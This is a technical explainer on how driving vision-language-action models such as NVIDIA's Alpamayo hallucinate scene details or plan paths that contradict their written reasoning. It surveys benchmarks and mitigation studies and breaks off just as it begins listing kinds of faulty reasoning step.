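# Scene hallucination and reasoning-to-action errors in driving vision-language models

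## How a driving model gets from camera images to words to a path

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. For example, given a photograph of a junction and a question about the color of the light, it answers in a sentence. A driving vision-language-action model (driving VLA) takes camera images and the car's recent motion and produces a reasoning trace and a trajectory. The reasoning trace is text that describes the scene, what the car will do and why. The trajectory is the planned path, given as a series of future positions over a few seconds.

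Alpamayo 1 is an open driving VLA from the chip maker NVIDIA. According to its model card (the fact sheet released with the model's files), it reads four frames from each of four cameras, covering 0.4 seconds, along with 16 recent positions of the car. It outputs a reasoning trace of variable length and 64 future positions, a tenth of a second apart. These positions cover 6.4 seconds, or roughly 90 metres of road at 50 km/h. To produce them, the network predicts an acceleration and a curvature for each step, and simple equations of motion turn these into positions, which keeps the path within what a car can physically do.

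### Why developers wanted the words

Networks that map sensor data straight to a path mostly learn by imitating recorded human driving. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, NVIDIA's researchers write that this approach is weakest in rare and dangerous situations, where the recordings hold few examples and a network has had little chance to learn why drivers act as they do. Ordinary driving data consist mostly of routine maneuvers. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) estimate that straight driving and regular turns make up about 90 percent of the maneuvers in nuScenes, a widely used dataset. A driver's actions often need explaining in a rare scene, such as a road closure, an accident site or an unusual obstacle, but not when the driver is holding a lane at constant speed.

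Researchers hoped written reasoning would help because large language models tend to do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps. A model that has never encountered this closure may still have learned from text what barriers and a person in a reflective vest imply, and could work out a response. NVIDIA's researchers also expected that the model could weigh alternatives in words before choosing one, that a second program could check the reasoning trace while the car drives, and that engineers could read the reasons afterwards. In early tests on difficult recorded scenes, a small version that wrote traces proposed six paths, and the best of the six was on average 0.868 metres from the path the human drove. For the same network without written reasoning, the distance was 0.994 metres.

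That gain doesn't show whether the words helped during training or on the road. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), separates language used for training, language used for planning on the road, and language used for explanation after the fact. A model can benefit from language in training without using it to plan, and there is direct evidence that some do. *TacitVLA* (2026) compares planners, in driving and in robot manipulation, that learned from identical sequences and differed only in whether they could read the current reasoning text. The planner that never read it performed as well as the one that did. Learning to write reasons had apparently improved the network, but reading them back had no measurable benefit. In the models that wrote out their reasons, the writing took 53 to 70 percent of the time for each call.

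### One half-closed lane, four kinds of error

Suppose a car approaches barriers that close the right half of its lane. A worker stands beside the barriers in plain view. The traffic light beyond them is red and has no arrow. A sound response is to slow down and move left.

The model may write that the light shows a green arrow when the images show none. This is a scene hallucination, a statement that describes an object, signal state or lane layout that the images do not show. Such a statement lacks grounding, meaning support from the images.

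The trace may also describe the barriers correctly but never mention the worker. Such omissions need a separate count because everything in the trace can still be true. They also take more judgment to score, because the scorer has to decide whether the missing detail matters. NVIDIA's labeling rules for Alpamayo require only the factors that influence the driving decision, so leaving out a parked car across the street is correct, while leaving out the worker is an error because the worker affects that decision.

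A logical slip is a step that does not follow from what came before it in the trace. An example is "Barriers close the right half of my lane, so the left lane is free." Even if the left lane is free, the inference is bad because the trace contains no observation of that lane.

In the last case, the model correctly writes "slow and move left" but plans to go straight on at the same speed. This is a reasoning-action mismatch. The half-closed lane example comes from Wagner and colleagues, who use nearly the same contradiction as their opening illustration.

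Finding hallucinations and omissions requires comparing the trace with the images. A logical slip is visible in the trace alone, while finding a mismatch requires comparing the trace with the trajectory. A plan can be unsafe even when the trace and trajectory match. If a model hallucinates a green arrow at a red light, writes "proceed through the light" and does so, its action matches its reasoning, but it runs the red light. A trajectory that stopped at the line would have contradicted the trace and prevented the violation.

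### Four routes from the text to the path

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in two steps. The model first samples a trace *c*, written in words, from p(*c* | *x*), where *x* is everything the model receives (camera frames, motion history and any text instructions). It then samples a trajectory *a* from p(*a* | *c*, *x*). The trajectory can therefore depend on both the trace and the original input, and the formula doesn't fix how much weight each gets. Developers have connected the trace to the trajectory in several ways.

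**Action tokens after the text.** Language models produce text in small units called tokens, each of which depends on everything before it. AutoVLA adds action tokens to the vocabulary, each standing for a short piece of physical movement. The model writes its reasoning, then continues the same sequence with action tokens, which a lookup table converts into a path. If the model writes about a green arrow that isn't there, that error becomes part of the context that the path depends on. The text can influence the path but doesn't determine it, because the context also includes the images and the motion history. If the car has been going straight at a steady speed, the most likely next movement may be more of the same, regardless of the text.

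**A separate diffusion planner.** In the Alpamayo family a VLM backbone writes a short "chain of causation", a statement that ties one driving decision to its causes. A second, smaller network then produces the path. It starts from random numbers in place of the 64 accelerations and curvatures and refines them, by default in ten steps:

a(t + 0.1) = a(t) + 0.1 · v(a(t), o, Reason)

Here *v* is the direction of correction that the planner computes, *o* the images and motion, and *Reason* the trace. The planner reads the internal values that the backbone stored while processing the images, motion and text, rather than the words of the trace. It can use the values from the images and ignore the rest, so the backbone can write "slow and move left" while the planner draws a straight line. NVIDIA also blocks the planner's errors from altering the backbone during the planner's training, so the backbone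 does not learn to write differently when the path is bad. *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that a model trained on demonstrations may name causes that are not in the scene and give explanations that contradict its trajectories. To address this, NVIDIA added a training stage that includes a reward for consistency.

**A planning token that bypasses the text.** ORION answers a series of questions about the scene and recommends an action, but its planner takes its input from a planning token, a list of numbers inside the language model, rather than from these sentences. The earlier answers can influence those numbers, but some of the information in them may not reach the token. The answers might mention the worker without the token reflecting it, or the car might slow for a worker the text never mentions. Manalu and colleagues left OmniDrive out of their experiments because its planning component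 does not depend on the generated reasoning at all.

Writing out reasoning word by word is slow, and a car has little time, so *Xiaomi OneVL* (Lu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written steps with a short run of internal vectors. According to the summary in *GeoVLDrive* (2026), two additional decoders train these vectors, one by recovering language from them and the other by predicting future camera frames. According to the *OneVL* model card, the second decoder is included because vectors that learn from language alone capture abstract labels and miss how a scene changes in space and time. The path comes from the vectors. Any readable explanation is also decoded from them, and it can be fluent but wrong. For example, the decoder might add a green arrow to the text that had no bearing on the path, and correcting the text would not change where the car goes.

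### Matching the text and following from it

It is easy to confuse whether the trajectory matches the text with whether the text caused the trajectory. An observer can check for a match by comparing the two, but no amount of comparison can establish causation.

When a model writes "slow and move left" at the barriers and plans a path that does both, the planner may still have detected the barriers from the images by itself. An experimenter can test this by keeping the images fixed, replacing the sentence with "continue straight at this speed" and running the planner again. If the path still bends left, the original sentence did not cause the bend. In principle, a path can also change whenever the wording changes, yet follow neither the old instruction nor the new one.

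Faithfulness is the degree to which the trace reflects what produced the trajectory. It belongs with the causal question, but it requires somewhat more than a causal effect. Manalu and colleagues also want the trace to name the things in the scene that influenced the plan. A trace that reliably matches the path can be used to predict what the car will do, even if it has no effect on the path. A safety system can correct bad driving by editing the trace only if the trace affects the path.

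### Scoring a trajectory

The most common score is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between matching points of two trajectories. Real trajectories have dozens of points, but this example uses two. The human driver slowed and moved left at the barriers. After one second the car was 9.5 metres ahead of its starting point, and after two seconds it was 18 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the left. The model planned to go straight at 10 metres per second, which would put the car 10 metres ahead after one second and 20 metres ahead after two.

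| Time | Human driver (ahead, left) | Model (ahead, left) | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 9.5 m, 0 m | 10 m, 0 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 s | 18 m, 1.5 m | 20 m, 0 m | √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 m |

The ADE is (0.5 + 2.5) / 2 = 1.5 metres. The final displacement error is the distance at the last point, 2.5 metres.

A more cautious plan might reach 9 metres after one second and, after two, 16 metres ahead and 3 metres to the left. Its distances from the human path are again 0.5 and 2.5 metres, so its ADE is also 1.5, even though the earlier plan heads for the barriers and this one stays well away from them. Researchers often report a more lenient variant, minADE, which counts only the best of several proposed paths. The 0.868 and 0.994 metres above are minADE scores. A car has to drive one path, and there is no way to know in advance which of the six is closest to what a human would have done.

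ADE can also compare two plans from the same model, such as the plans it produces before and after someone alters the trace. It then measures how far the plan moved, not whether either plan was good.

Scores like these usually come from an open-loop test, which compares a plan with recorded driving and never executes it. The straight-on plan is scored as 1.5 metres off, but the next image still comes from the recording, in which the car moved left. In a closed-loop test, the plan moves a simulated car and changes what the model sees next. As the barriers get closer, the model may notice and brake, or it may hit them, and small errors can accumulate from plan to plan. *Alpamayo-R1* treats it as well established that good open-loop scores do not guarantee good closed-loop driving. Closed-loop tests also have limitations. In the simulation that NVIDIA used for that paper, other vehicles and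 pedestrians repeated their recorded movements and could not react to the car.

### The versions of Alpamayo

Alpamayo appears throughout the research on these errors, and results for one version may not hold for another. The first version, Alpamayo-R1, is the most confusing. Manalu and colleagues describe the released model as trained only by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating demonstrations, but the Alpamayo-R1 paper describes a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own traces and paths and training rewards the better ones.

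NVIDIA's own pages confirm Manalu and colleagues' account. According to the code repository for NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1*, the 10-billion-parameter model did not go through reinforcement learning, and the release does not include the reinforcement-learning weights. The paper's experiments also used two front cameras, while the released model takes four. The paper therefore reports gains in consistency for a model that outside researchers could not download. A later fact sheet, NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), presents reinforcement learning as part of training for the whole family and does not mention the exception, so a reader who consults only that page will wrongly conclude that the 10-billion-parameter model went through it.

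NVIDIA renamed Alpamayo-R1 to Alpamayo 1 in January 2026 and now lists it as Alpamayo 1 Nano. Later versions did receive reinforcement learning, according to NVIDIA's announcements of Alpamayo 1.5 (*Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs*, 2026) and Alpamayo 2 Super (*Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*). The newest version, Alpamayo 2 Edge, appears in NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026).

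| Version | Date | Parameters | Backbone | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 (formerly Alpamayo-R1) | Weights 3 December 2025 | 10 billion | Cosmos-Reason | Demonstrations only |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Weights 19 March 2026 | 10 billion | Cosmos-Reason2 | Reinforcement learning added |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | Weights 4 August 2026 | 34 billion | Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner | Reinforcement learning added |
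| Alpamayo 2 Edge | Announced 10 November 2026 | 2 billion | Cosmos 3 Edge | Closed-loop reinforcement learning added |

NVIDIA intends the first three to run in data centers as teacher models, from which developers derive smaller models for cars. Only Alpamayo 2 Edge is meant to run on the vehicle's own computer. It generates reasoning only when needed, so there may be no reasoning trace to check for a routine stretch of road.

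According to NVIDIA, Alpamayo 1.5 differs from the first version in its backbone as well as its post-training, and it adds navigation guidance and support for varying numbers of cameras. Manalu and colleagues treat post-training as the only difference, which would make the pair a natural experiment on reinforcement learning. Given the other changes, if Alpamayo 1.5 responds more strongly to its own words, reinforcement learning is only one of several possible reasons.

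## Question-answering tests of what the models say they see

The most direct way to find out what a model sees is to show it a picture of a road and ask about it. For the half-closed lane described earlier, a tester could ask what color the light is or who is standing near the barriers, then compare the answers with human labels for the image. The test needs no car or simulator, so researchers can put thousands of questions to a dozen models cheaply. However, a model can often answer correctly without using the picture.

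### DriveBench and the black image

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, Xie, Kong and colleagues showed how large this problem was. They tested 12 VLMs on DriveBench, their benchmark of 20,498 question-answer pairs about 19,200 images. The questions came from DriveLM, an existing set of written questions about nuScenes scenes, and covered what other road users are doing, what they will do next, what the car should do and how the car itself is moving.

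Each model was tested in 17 settings. One used clean images, and fifteen used images degraded by problems such as fog, snow, darkness, water on the lens, motion blur, a dead camera or transmission errors. In the last setting, the image was entirely black, so the model had only the text of the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the multiple-choice perception questions, which are mostly about how another vehicle is moving.

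| Answering | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.3 | not tested |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 |

GPT-4o did as well without an image as with one. Damaging the images also had little effect on most models' scores, but people did noticeably worse, so the damage hid information that mattered for the answers.

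The models managed this partly because the correct answers were unevenly distributed. In the source questions about the car's own movement, 78.6 percent of the correct answers were "Going Ahead", so a program could get that score by always giving that answer. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the options for DriveBench, but apparently not completely. They found that LLaVA-1.5 answered "Going Ahead" to the perception questions whatever the image showed and still scored 50 percent, which implies that about half of the correct answers were "Going Ahead". Against that baseline, GPT-4o's 59 percent is much weaker evidence that it was using the images.

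Loose scoring also hid how little some answers depended on the images. An older language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, graded open answers against a rubric. GPT-4o's planning answers scored 75.75 out of 100 with clean images and 73.21 with black ones, probably because advice such as slowing down and keeping a distance suits almost any road. Scores based on word overlap were even less reliable. A model that its developers had fine-tuned on DriveLM had mainly learned how the reference answers were phrased, so it beat every other model on overlap but fell behind GPT-4o and the larger Qwen2-VL when graded on content.

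The three models whose scores collapsed on black images may have behaved better than the others. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the image damage in the question, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy dropped by about 20 points, and it more often answered that the image did not allow a conclusion. The scoring counts that answer as an error, though a driver would want to hear it.

These scores are out of date, since newer models have replaced all twelve. They are also weak evidence of how models handle difficult scenes, because Xie and colleagues removed questions that depended on a turn signal, a partly hidden car or a long stretch of time. The black-image control is still useful, because a score on a driving question means very little until someone has checked what the same model scores with black images in place of the real ones.

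### Newer models in glare, fog and snow

In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models with at most 10 billion parameters, including Alpamayo 1.5, which can answer questions as well as plan. They used four question sets and degraded each image with glare, fog, motion blur or blurred patches on the lens.

The results depended on the type of question. On 1,000 questions from French driving-theory tests, the models got between 44 and 55 percent wrong with clean images, and damaging the images changed this by only a couple of points. On 1,117 questions about nuScenes scenes, such as the number or status of objects, they got between 50 and 65 percent wrong with clean images. Glare reduced accuracy on these questions from 42.1 to 29.5 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and from 50.0 to 45.1 percent for Alpamayo 1.5. The theory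 questions also test knowledge of the rules, which doesn't depend on the image, so stable scores there are weak evidence of robust vision.

The models' confidence did not fall with their accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on the nuScenes questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 49.5 points with clean images, and glare widened it to 63.4. A safety system that relied on the model's confidence to discard bad answers would have kept many of them.

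*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real bad weather instead of synthetic damage. It has more than 13,000 multiple-choice test questions about some 1,300 frames recorded in fog, rain, snow, sleet and normal conditions. Each question comes with a camera image and two overhead views, one made from laser range measurements (lidar) and one from radar. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

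| Model | How well each sensor observes an object | Where things are | Which cautious action to take | Whether a path is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7 | 88.0 | 99.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 41.4 | 67.1 | 99.8 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5 | 41.9 | 61.0 | 92.2 | 54.5 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 14.3 | 32.6 | 99.6 | 42.5 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models recognize that caution is needed but fail to identify the danger. However, a model with a fixed preference for the most cautious option would also score close to 100. A control test using black images would distinguish between these explanations.

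In the first column, Alpamayo's 14.3 percent is well below the score expected from guessing at random among three levels of visibility, so the model probably failed to handle the task at all. It normally receives only camera images, and its worst results came from the radar pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have an advantage because Yan and colleagues used it to refine the labels and questions. This is unlikely to explain its whole lead, since people then checked every question and InternVL3-38B, which also helped write them, scored poorly.

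The study also does not show that bad weather reliably makes answers worse. Yan and colleagues write that most models did best in normal weather, but they give results by weather only for the questions on how well a single sensor observes an object. On those questions, seven of the eleven off-the-shelf models did better in at least one kind of bad weather than in normal weather. GPT-5 scored 39.6 percent in normal weather and 53.6 percent in sleet. Perhaps the most common correct answer changes with the weather, and in some bad weather it matches the answer some models tend to give.

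### Inventing and missing

*BetterCheck* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) counted things the models invented separately from things they missed. The scores discussed so far don't separate the two, so a wrong count of pedestrians could be either. The study used 500 front-camera images from 20 scenes in Waymo's public driving data. Three models each listed the types of object in every image three times, and people then checked every short sentence against the image and Waymo's labels for road users.

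GPT-4o failed to mention 22 percent of the labeled road users, LLaVA 44 percent and MiniCPM-V 74 percent. None of the three invented any road users, but LLaVA repeatedly described fire hydrants and parking meters that weren't there. At least one sentence was false in 28 percent of LLaVA's captions, compared with 12 percent of MiniCPM-V's and 3 percent of GPT-4o's.

The finding of zero invented pedestrians is only limited reassurance. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues attribute it to Waymo's labels, which they say are so complete that no model could find a pedestrian the labelers had missed. But complete labels wouldn't prevent a model from inventing a pedestrian, though they would make the error easy to catch. The format of the captions also hides some inventions. If a scene contains one real pedestrian, the caption "There are people" is true even when the model has added four imaginary ones.

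MiniCPM-V's 74 percent omission rate is doubtful for a different reason. It is the worst of the three, yet the study describes the model as hardly missing anything. MiniCPM-V often wrote long sentences, and the researchers discarded any sentence over 50 characters, so some of the "missed" road users may have been in the discarded text. GPT-4o followed the format closely, so its 22 percent is the most reliable of the three figures.

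*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) uses a stricter scheme that counts added objects, missing objects and wrong quantities, and treats the color of a traffic light as part of the object's name. A model that reports a red light as green has therefore added one object and missed another. Counting the two errors separately is sensible because they have different consequences. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues argue that an invented road user only slows the car down, while a missed one can lead to disaster. Their argument holds for pedestrians, but not for signals such as the invented green arrow.

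Yes/no questions can also separate the two errors. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tests six open models on 26,788 yes/no questions about bad weather and junctions. The next table covers the weather questions. The wrong "yes" rate is the share of questions with the true answer "no" that the model answered "yes", and the wrong "no" rate is the reverse.

| Model | Correct overall (%) | Wrong "yes" (%) | Wrong "no" (%) |
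|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 78.3 | 18.5 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2 | 21.0 | 27.2 |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8 | 32.6 | 14.2 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7 | 34.2 | 32.2 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7 | 14.2 | 56.2 |
| Moondream 2B | 60.1 | 53.5 | 24.0 |

PaliGemma and SmolVLM have the same overall accuracy, but SmolVLM denies more than half of the things that are true, while PaliGemma errs about equally in both directions. The columns are only a rough guide to hallucination and omission, because many of the questions ask for a decision, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. A model can answer such a question wrongly even when it has correctly recognized that it is raining.

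In November 2026, Gangisetty and colleagues also repeated the blind test, and the models still gave confident driving decisions without an image. The problem that DriveBench exposed therefore persists in newer models, at least small open ones.

### Unusual objects, signals and lanes

*Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-Driving Corner Cases* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced CODA-LM, an early attempt to test models on unusual road objects. Models had to describe a difficult scene, describe one marked object in it and suggest how to drive. A text-only language model then graded the answers against reference descriptions. The grades combine accuracy with completeness and usefulness, so they do not show how often a model invented an object.

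The newer tests cover signals better than rare objects. Gangisetty and colleagues include traffic lights, pedestrian-heavy junctions and highway merges, and report that the models' spatial reasoning is weak at junctions. They also added fog, rain or snow to clear-weather images without changing the rest of the scene, and found that the models often failed to adjust their answers.

The weather results offer a rough comparison of ordinary and less ordinary conditions. All six models did best at night. Moondream answered 80.2 percent of night questions correctly, but only 36.6 percent of those about clear daytime scenes. It also has the strongest tendency to say "yes", which would raise its score where headlights and extra caution are the right answer and lower it on a sunny day. Accuracy in a given condition therefore reflects a model's answering habits as well as its perception.

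*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) tests whether a model recognizes that it hasn't seen enough to answer a question. Its benchmark, DriveAnswer, contains 20,151 questions about positions, motion, changes over time and relations to the mapped road. Each question comes in two versions. One includes the camera views and frames the model needs. The other leaves some of them out, such as the earlier frames that would show whether a car is moving, and the only correct response is to abstain.

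The best model without special training answered 67.31 percent of questions correctly when it had the evidence, but it passed the full test on only 21.55 percent of question pairs. The full test requires a correct answer with the evidence, abstention without it, and correct boxes around every relevant object. The boxes account for part of the drop, so a failed pair doesn't necessarily mean that the model answered without evidence. DriveAnswer comes closest to testing what matters in the half-closed lane, where a model that can't see past the barriers should say that it doesn't know whether the left lane is free.

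These tests show that models hallucinate, and on which kinds of question, but none of them compares the hallucination rate in rare scenes, such as road closures or accident sites, with the rate in comparable scenes of ordinary streets.

### Where the mistakes come from

Researchers have proposed several causes, and they can add up. Take a model that reports a pedestrian on an empty crosswalk.

A model may report an absent object because of associations learned in training. Crosswalks and pedestrians often appear together in training text and captions, so "pedestrian" is a likely word after "crosswalk", whatever the image shows. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), a study of general VLMs, isolates this cause by asking about absent objects that are unrelated to the scene and absent objects that would fit it, such as a chair beside a table. If a model answers "yes" mainly for the objects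 that would fit, it is relying on what usually occurs together. LLaVA's hallucinated parking meters seem to have the same cause, since parking meters are common on streets with parked cars.

The wording of a question can also bias the model's answer. "What is the pedestrian on the crosswalk doing?" implies that there is one. Even neutral wording can leak information. DriveBench identified objects by camera and pixel position, and an object near the middle of the front image is probably a car going straight ahead. Gangisetty and colleagues found that models answered consistently when the researchers reworded a question but performed close to chance when they negated it. A model that answers "yes" to both "Is a pedestrian present?" and "Is no pedestrian present?" is responding to the word "pedestrian" and ignoring the negation.

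An object's size and distance affect how much the image can correct these expectations. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, placed objects at distances from 5 to 50 metres in simulated street scenes. At 30 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in about two seconds, a traffic barrel filled only 34 by 43 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 image. Up to about 20 metres, the models' internal values showed almost perfectly whether a pedestrian or barrel was there. Beyond that, the signal weakened faster for barrels than for pedestrians, which are larger and probably more common in the training data.

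The same study provides the best evidence for the last cause, in which the model has the visual information but doesn't use it. Theodoridis and colleagues made sets of images that differed in only one detail, such as which blinker on a truck was lit. They recorded the numbers inside the model as it processed each image and used them to train a linear probe, a very simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the probe can tell left from right on new images, those numbers must contain the information in an accessible form. The researchers then asked the model about the same detail.

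With the truck 5 metres away, InternVL3.5 named the correct blinker 50 percent of the time, which is chance level. The probe on the same model's last layer was right 99.9 percent of the time. DriveFusionQA, which its developers had fine-tuned for driving, also scored 50 percent, against 89.2 percent for the probe. Theodoridis and colleagues call this gap a cognitive failure, and reserve the term perceptual failure for cases where the probe can't recover the information either. The results for pedestrians' walking direction come close to a perceptual failure, with the models near chance and the probes at only 60 to 67 percent.

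A probe might pick up a pattern that plays no part in the model's answers. To check, the researchers shifted the model's internal values in the direction the probe had learned and asked for a description of the image. In nearly every valid case, the description no longer mentioned the person but was otherwise accurate. So the model uses this information when it describes an image, at least for the presence of objects. Part of the failure may occur at the last step, where several near-synonyms split the probability between them and a wrong answer ends up with the highest probability.

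Not every model showed cognitive failure; Qwen3-VL and Ovis2.5 named the correct blinker every time. All the models had fewer than 4 billion parameters, the images came from a simulator, and each blinker accuracy figure is based on only about 100 images, so these percentages are not reliable estimates of how a large model would perform on a real road.

Mammen and colleagues found similar evidence in a bigger model on real images. They tested a method that strengthens the parts of an image the model's own attention picks out. The method adds no new information, yet it raised Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy on clean images by 7.4 points on the theory questions and 8.0 points on the nuScenes questions. Some of what the model got wrong must therefore have been visible to it already. But the method lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the nuScenes questions by 4.0 points, and it made Alpamayo worse on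 a set of questions about distance and heading.

A sharper camera or a better vision component could help a model detect a distant barrel, but it would not stop the model from misreporting a blinker it has already registered.

### Choosing the caption that agrees with the others

If hallucinations were random, different models would rarely produce the same one, and one could find false captions by looking for those that differ from the rest. *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Long, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to select captions without needing the correct answer or access to the models' internals.

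Several models describe the same image. A separate program turns each caption into a list of 1,024 numbers (an embedding) that places captions with similar meanings close together. Stacked as rows, the embeddings form a matrix M, which the method splits into two parts:

M = R + E

R is a simplified version of M that represents what the captions have in common. It is built from the few patterns that account for at least 95 percent of the variation in the captions. E is what remains of M. The length of a caption's row in E is its hallucination score, and the method selects the caption with the lowest score.

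Long and colleagues tested caption selection on 300 nuScenes images with three small models. To provoke mistakes, they shrank the images to about 400 by 300 pixels and made the models' wording more random. Without selection, 71 to 80 percent of the captions were free of hallucinations, depending on the model. Selecting across the three models raised this to 87 percent. That is a gain of 7 to 16 percentage points over the individual models, though the paper describes it as a 19 percent improvement. Having the models debate and revise their captions gave 79 to 82 percent and took at least twice as long as selection. Selection took 0.84 seconds per scene, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 12 metres.

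Choosing among ten captions from a single model helped much less, with gains of 1 to 7 points. A model tends to repeat its own mistakes, so agreement among its captions is weak evidence that they are correct. The same problem appeared in *BetterCheck*, where Mahawatta Dona and colleagues had each model check its sentences against its other captions of the same image. LLaVA accepted about 75 percent of its own false sentences. If all three captions mention nonexistent parking meters, for example, each caption supports the error in the others.

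Different models can also share an error, and the method can then rank a correct caption last. Suppose an embedding had just two numbers, the first for "there is a car" and the second for "there is a pedestrian". The image shows a car and no pedestrian. Nine captions mention both, so each is (1, 1), and one caption correctly mentions only the car, so it is (1, 0). The strongest shared pattern points almost exactly along (1, 1) and accounts for 97 percent of the variation, which is enough for the method to stop there. The nine false captions each get a hallucination score of 0.04, while the correct one gets 0.69.

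Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct an error that all the models make. The example shows that it can also fail when one model gets the scene right, because it treats agreement among models as truth. Shared errors are likely, since models learn from similar text and images and small, distant objects are hard for all of them. Rare scenes should be the worst case, since common expectations are most often wrong there.

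The 87 percent figure also doesn't account for omissions. Long and colleagues counted a selected caption as a success if none of its sentences was false, so a caption that left out the worker beside the barriers could pass. If only one model's caption mentioned the worker, the method might discard that caption because it differed from the others.

### From answers to driving

A wrong answer does not necessarily lead to a wrong path, because a planner like Alpamayo's does not take the words themselves as input. InternVL3.5 encoded the truck's blinker internally but still named the wrong one, so a planner attached to a model like it might respond to the blinker correctly. Question-answering tests check only the answer, not the path a planner would produce.

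Asking about a traffic light also directs the model's attention to it, which doesn't happen in ordinary driving. *VLADriveBench* (2026) instead examines the traces that Alpamayo 1 writes unprompted, and reports hallucination rates of 6 to 18 percent as the car approaches a red light. Questions about why the car should brake test another ability, since a model can name every object correctly and still choose the wrong one as the cause.

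Finally, the percentages depend on which questions the researchers chose. If half the questions in a set concern things that aren't there, a model has far more opportunities to invent something than it would on a normal drive. A 20 percent rate of wrong "yes" answers therefore can't be converted into errors per kilometre. Many of these tests also use single images, while a moving car gets new ones several times a second. Such tests count an invented pedestrian as one wrong answer whether it would vanish in the next frame or persist for three seconds, though the first may cause a brief touch of the brakes and the second may bring the car to a stop in traffic.

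## Tests of the reasoning between seeing and deciding

A model can describe the half-closed lane correctly, including the barriers, the worker and the red light, and still decide to keep going. To find such errors, a tester has to ask the model both what it sees and what it concludes, ideally about the same image.

### Perception scores and decision scores

*Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 6,650 multiple-choice questions on 1,295 front-camera images from three public datasets. The benchmark appeared in January under an earlier title, AutoDriDM. The questions have three levels. At the object level, a model picks the object that matters most to the driver and identifies its state, such as the color of a traffic light. At the scene level, it identifies the weather and lighting, then any special circumstances such as roadworks or an accident. At the decision level,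 it picks the best action and rates the risk of another action, such as speeding up.

Two experienced drivers answered every question independently, and a third person settled disagreements. The models write their reasoning before they answer, but only the answer counts toward the score. The table shows four models' scores in percent.

| Model | Key object | Its state | Weather and light | Special circumstances | Best action | Risk of an action |
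|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67.5 | 73.7 | 92.5 | 46.4 | 57.0 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9 | 74.4 | 76.7 | 25.6 | 49.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 68.1 | 68.2 | 77.2 | 37.6 | 54.7 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.6 | 59.3 | 65.2 | 33.6 | 40.9 | 35.5 |

The two Qwen models find the key object about equally often, but the larger one is much better at choosing an action. Tang and colleagues also calculated how strongly these models' success on one task correlated with success on another. Most of the correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so better perception did not reliably bring better decisions.

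The link is weak, but the correlation of 0.2 understates it, because two tasks with different success rates cannot reach a correlation of 1. Even if Qwen 7B had chosen the right action only on images where it also found the key object, the correlation would have been about 0.6. Lucky guesses lower it further. A decision also depends on more than one object. A model that correctly names the barriers as the key object but misses the worker may reason soundly and still choose the wrong action.

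A test with 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes gives a clearer sign of a problem. LLaVA 7B chose the best action for 44.6 percent of individual images but never for both images in a pair. If its successes had been independent, it would have been right on both images in about 20 percent of pairs. One would expect zero if the model gave both images the same answer even when a small difference, such as a pedestrian, changed the best action.

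Tang and colleagues also scored about 1,600 questions on high-risk scenes separately. GPT-4.1 chose the best action more often on these questions than overall (71.8 percent against 57.0 percent), while Qwen 7B did so less often (33.4 percent against 40.9 percent). But the rating scale defines high risk as a situation that calls for immediate action, such as braking, so "slow down" is probably the right answer more often in these scenes. A model that tends to choose cautious actions would score higher on them without reasoning any better.

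High-risk scenes are not necessarily rare. The question on special circumstances comes closer to testing rare scenes, and GPT-4.1 scored highest on it among the eleven models in the main comparison, with 46.4 percent. An answer with even one wrong choice gets no credit.

### Kinds of faulty step

Tang and colleagues sorted the flaws in the models' written reasoning into nine categories. Three mainly concern the step from what a model has seen to what it decides. The examples here apply these three to the half-closed lane.

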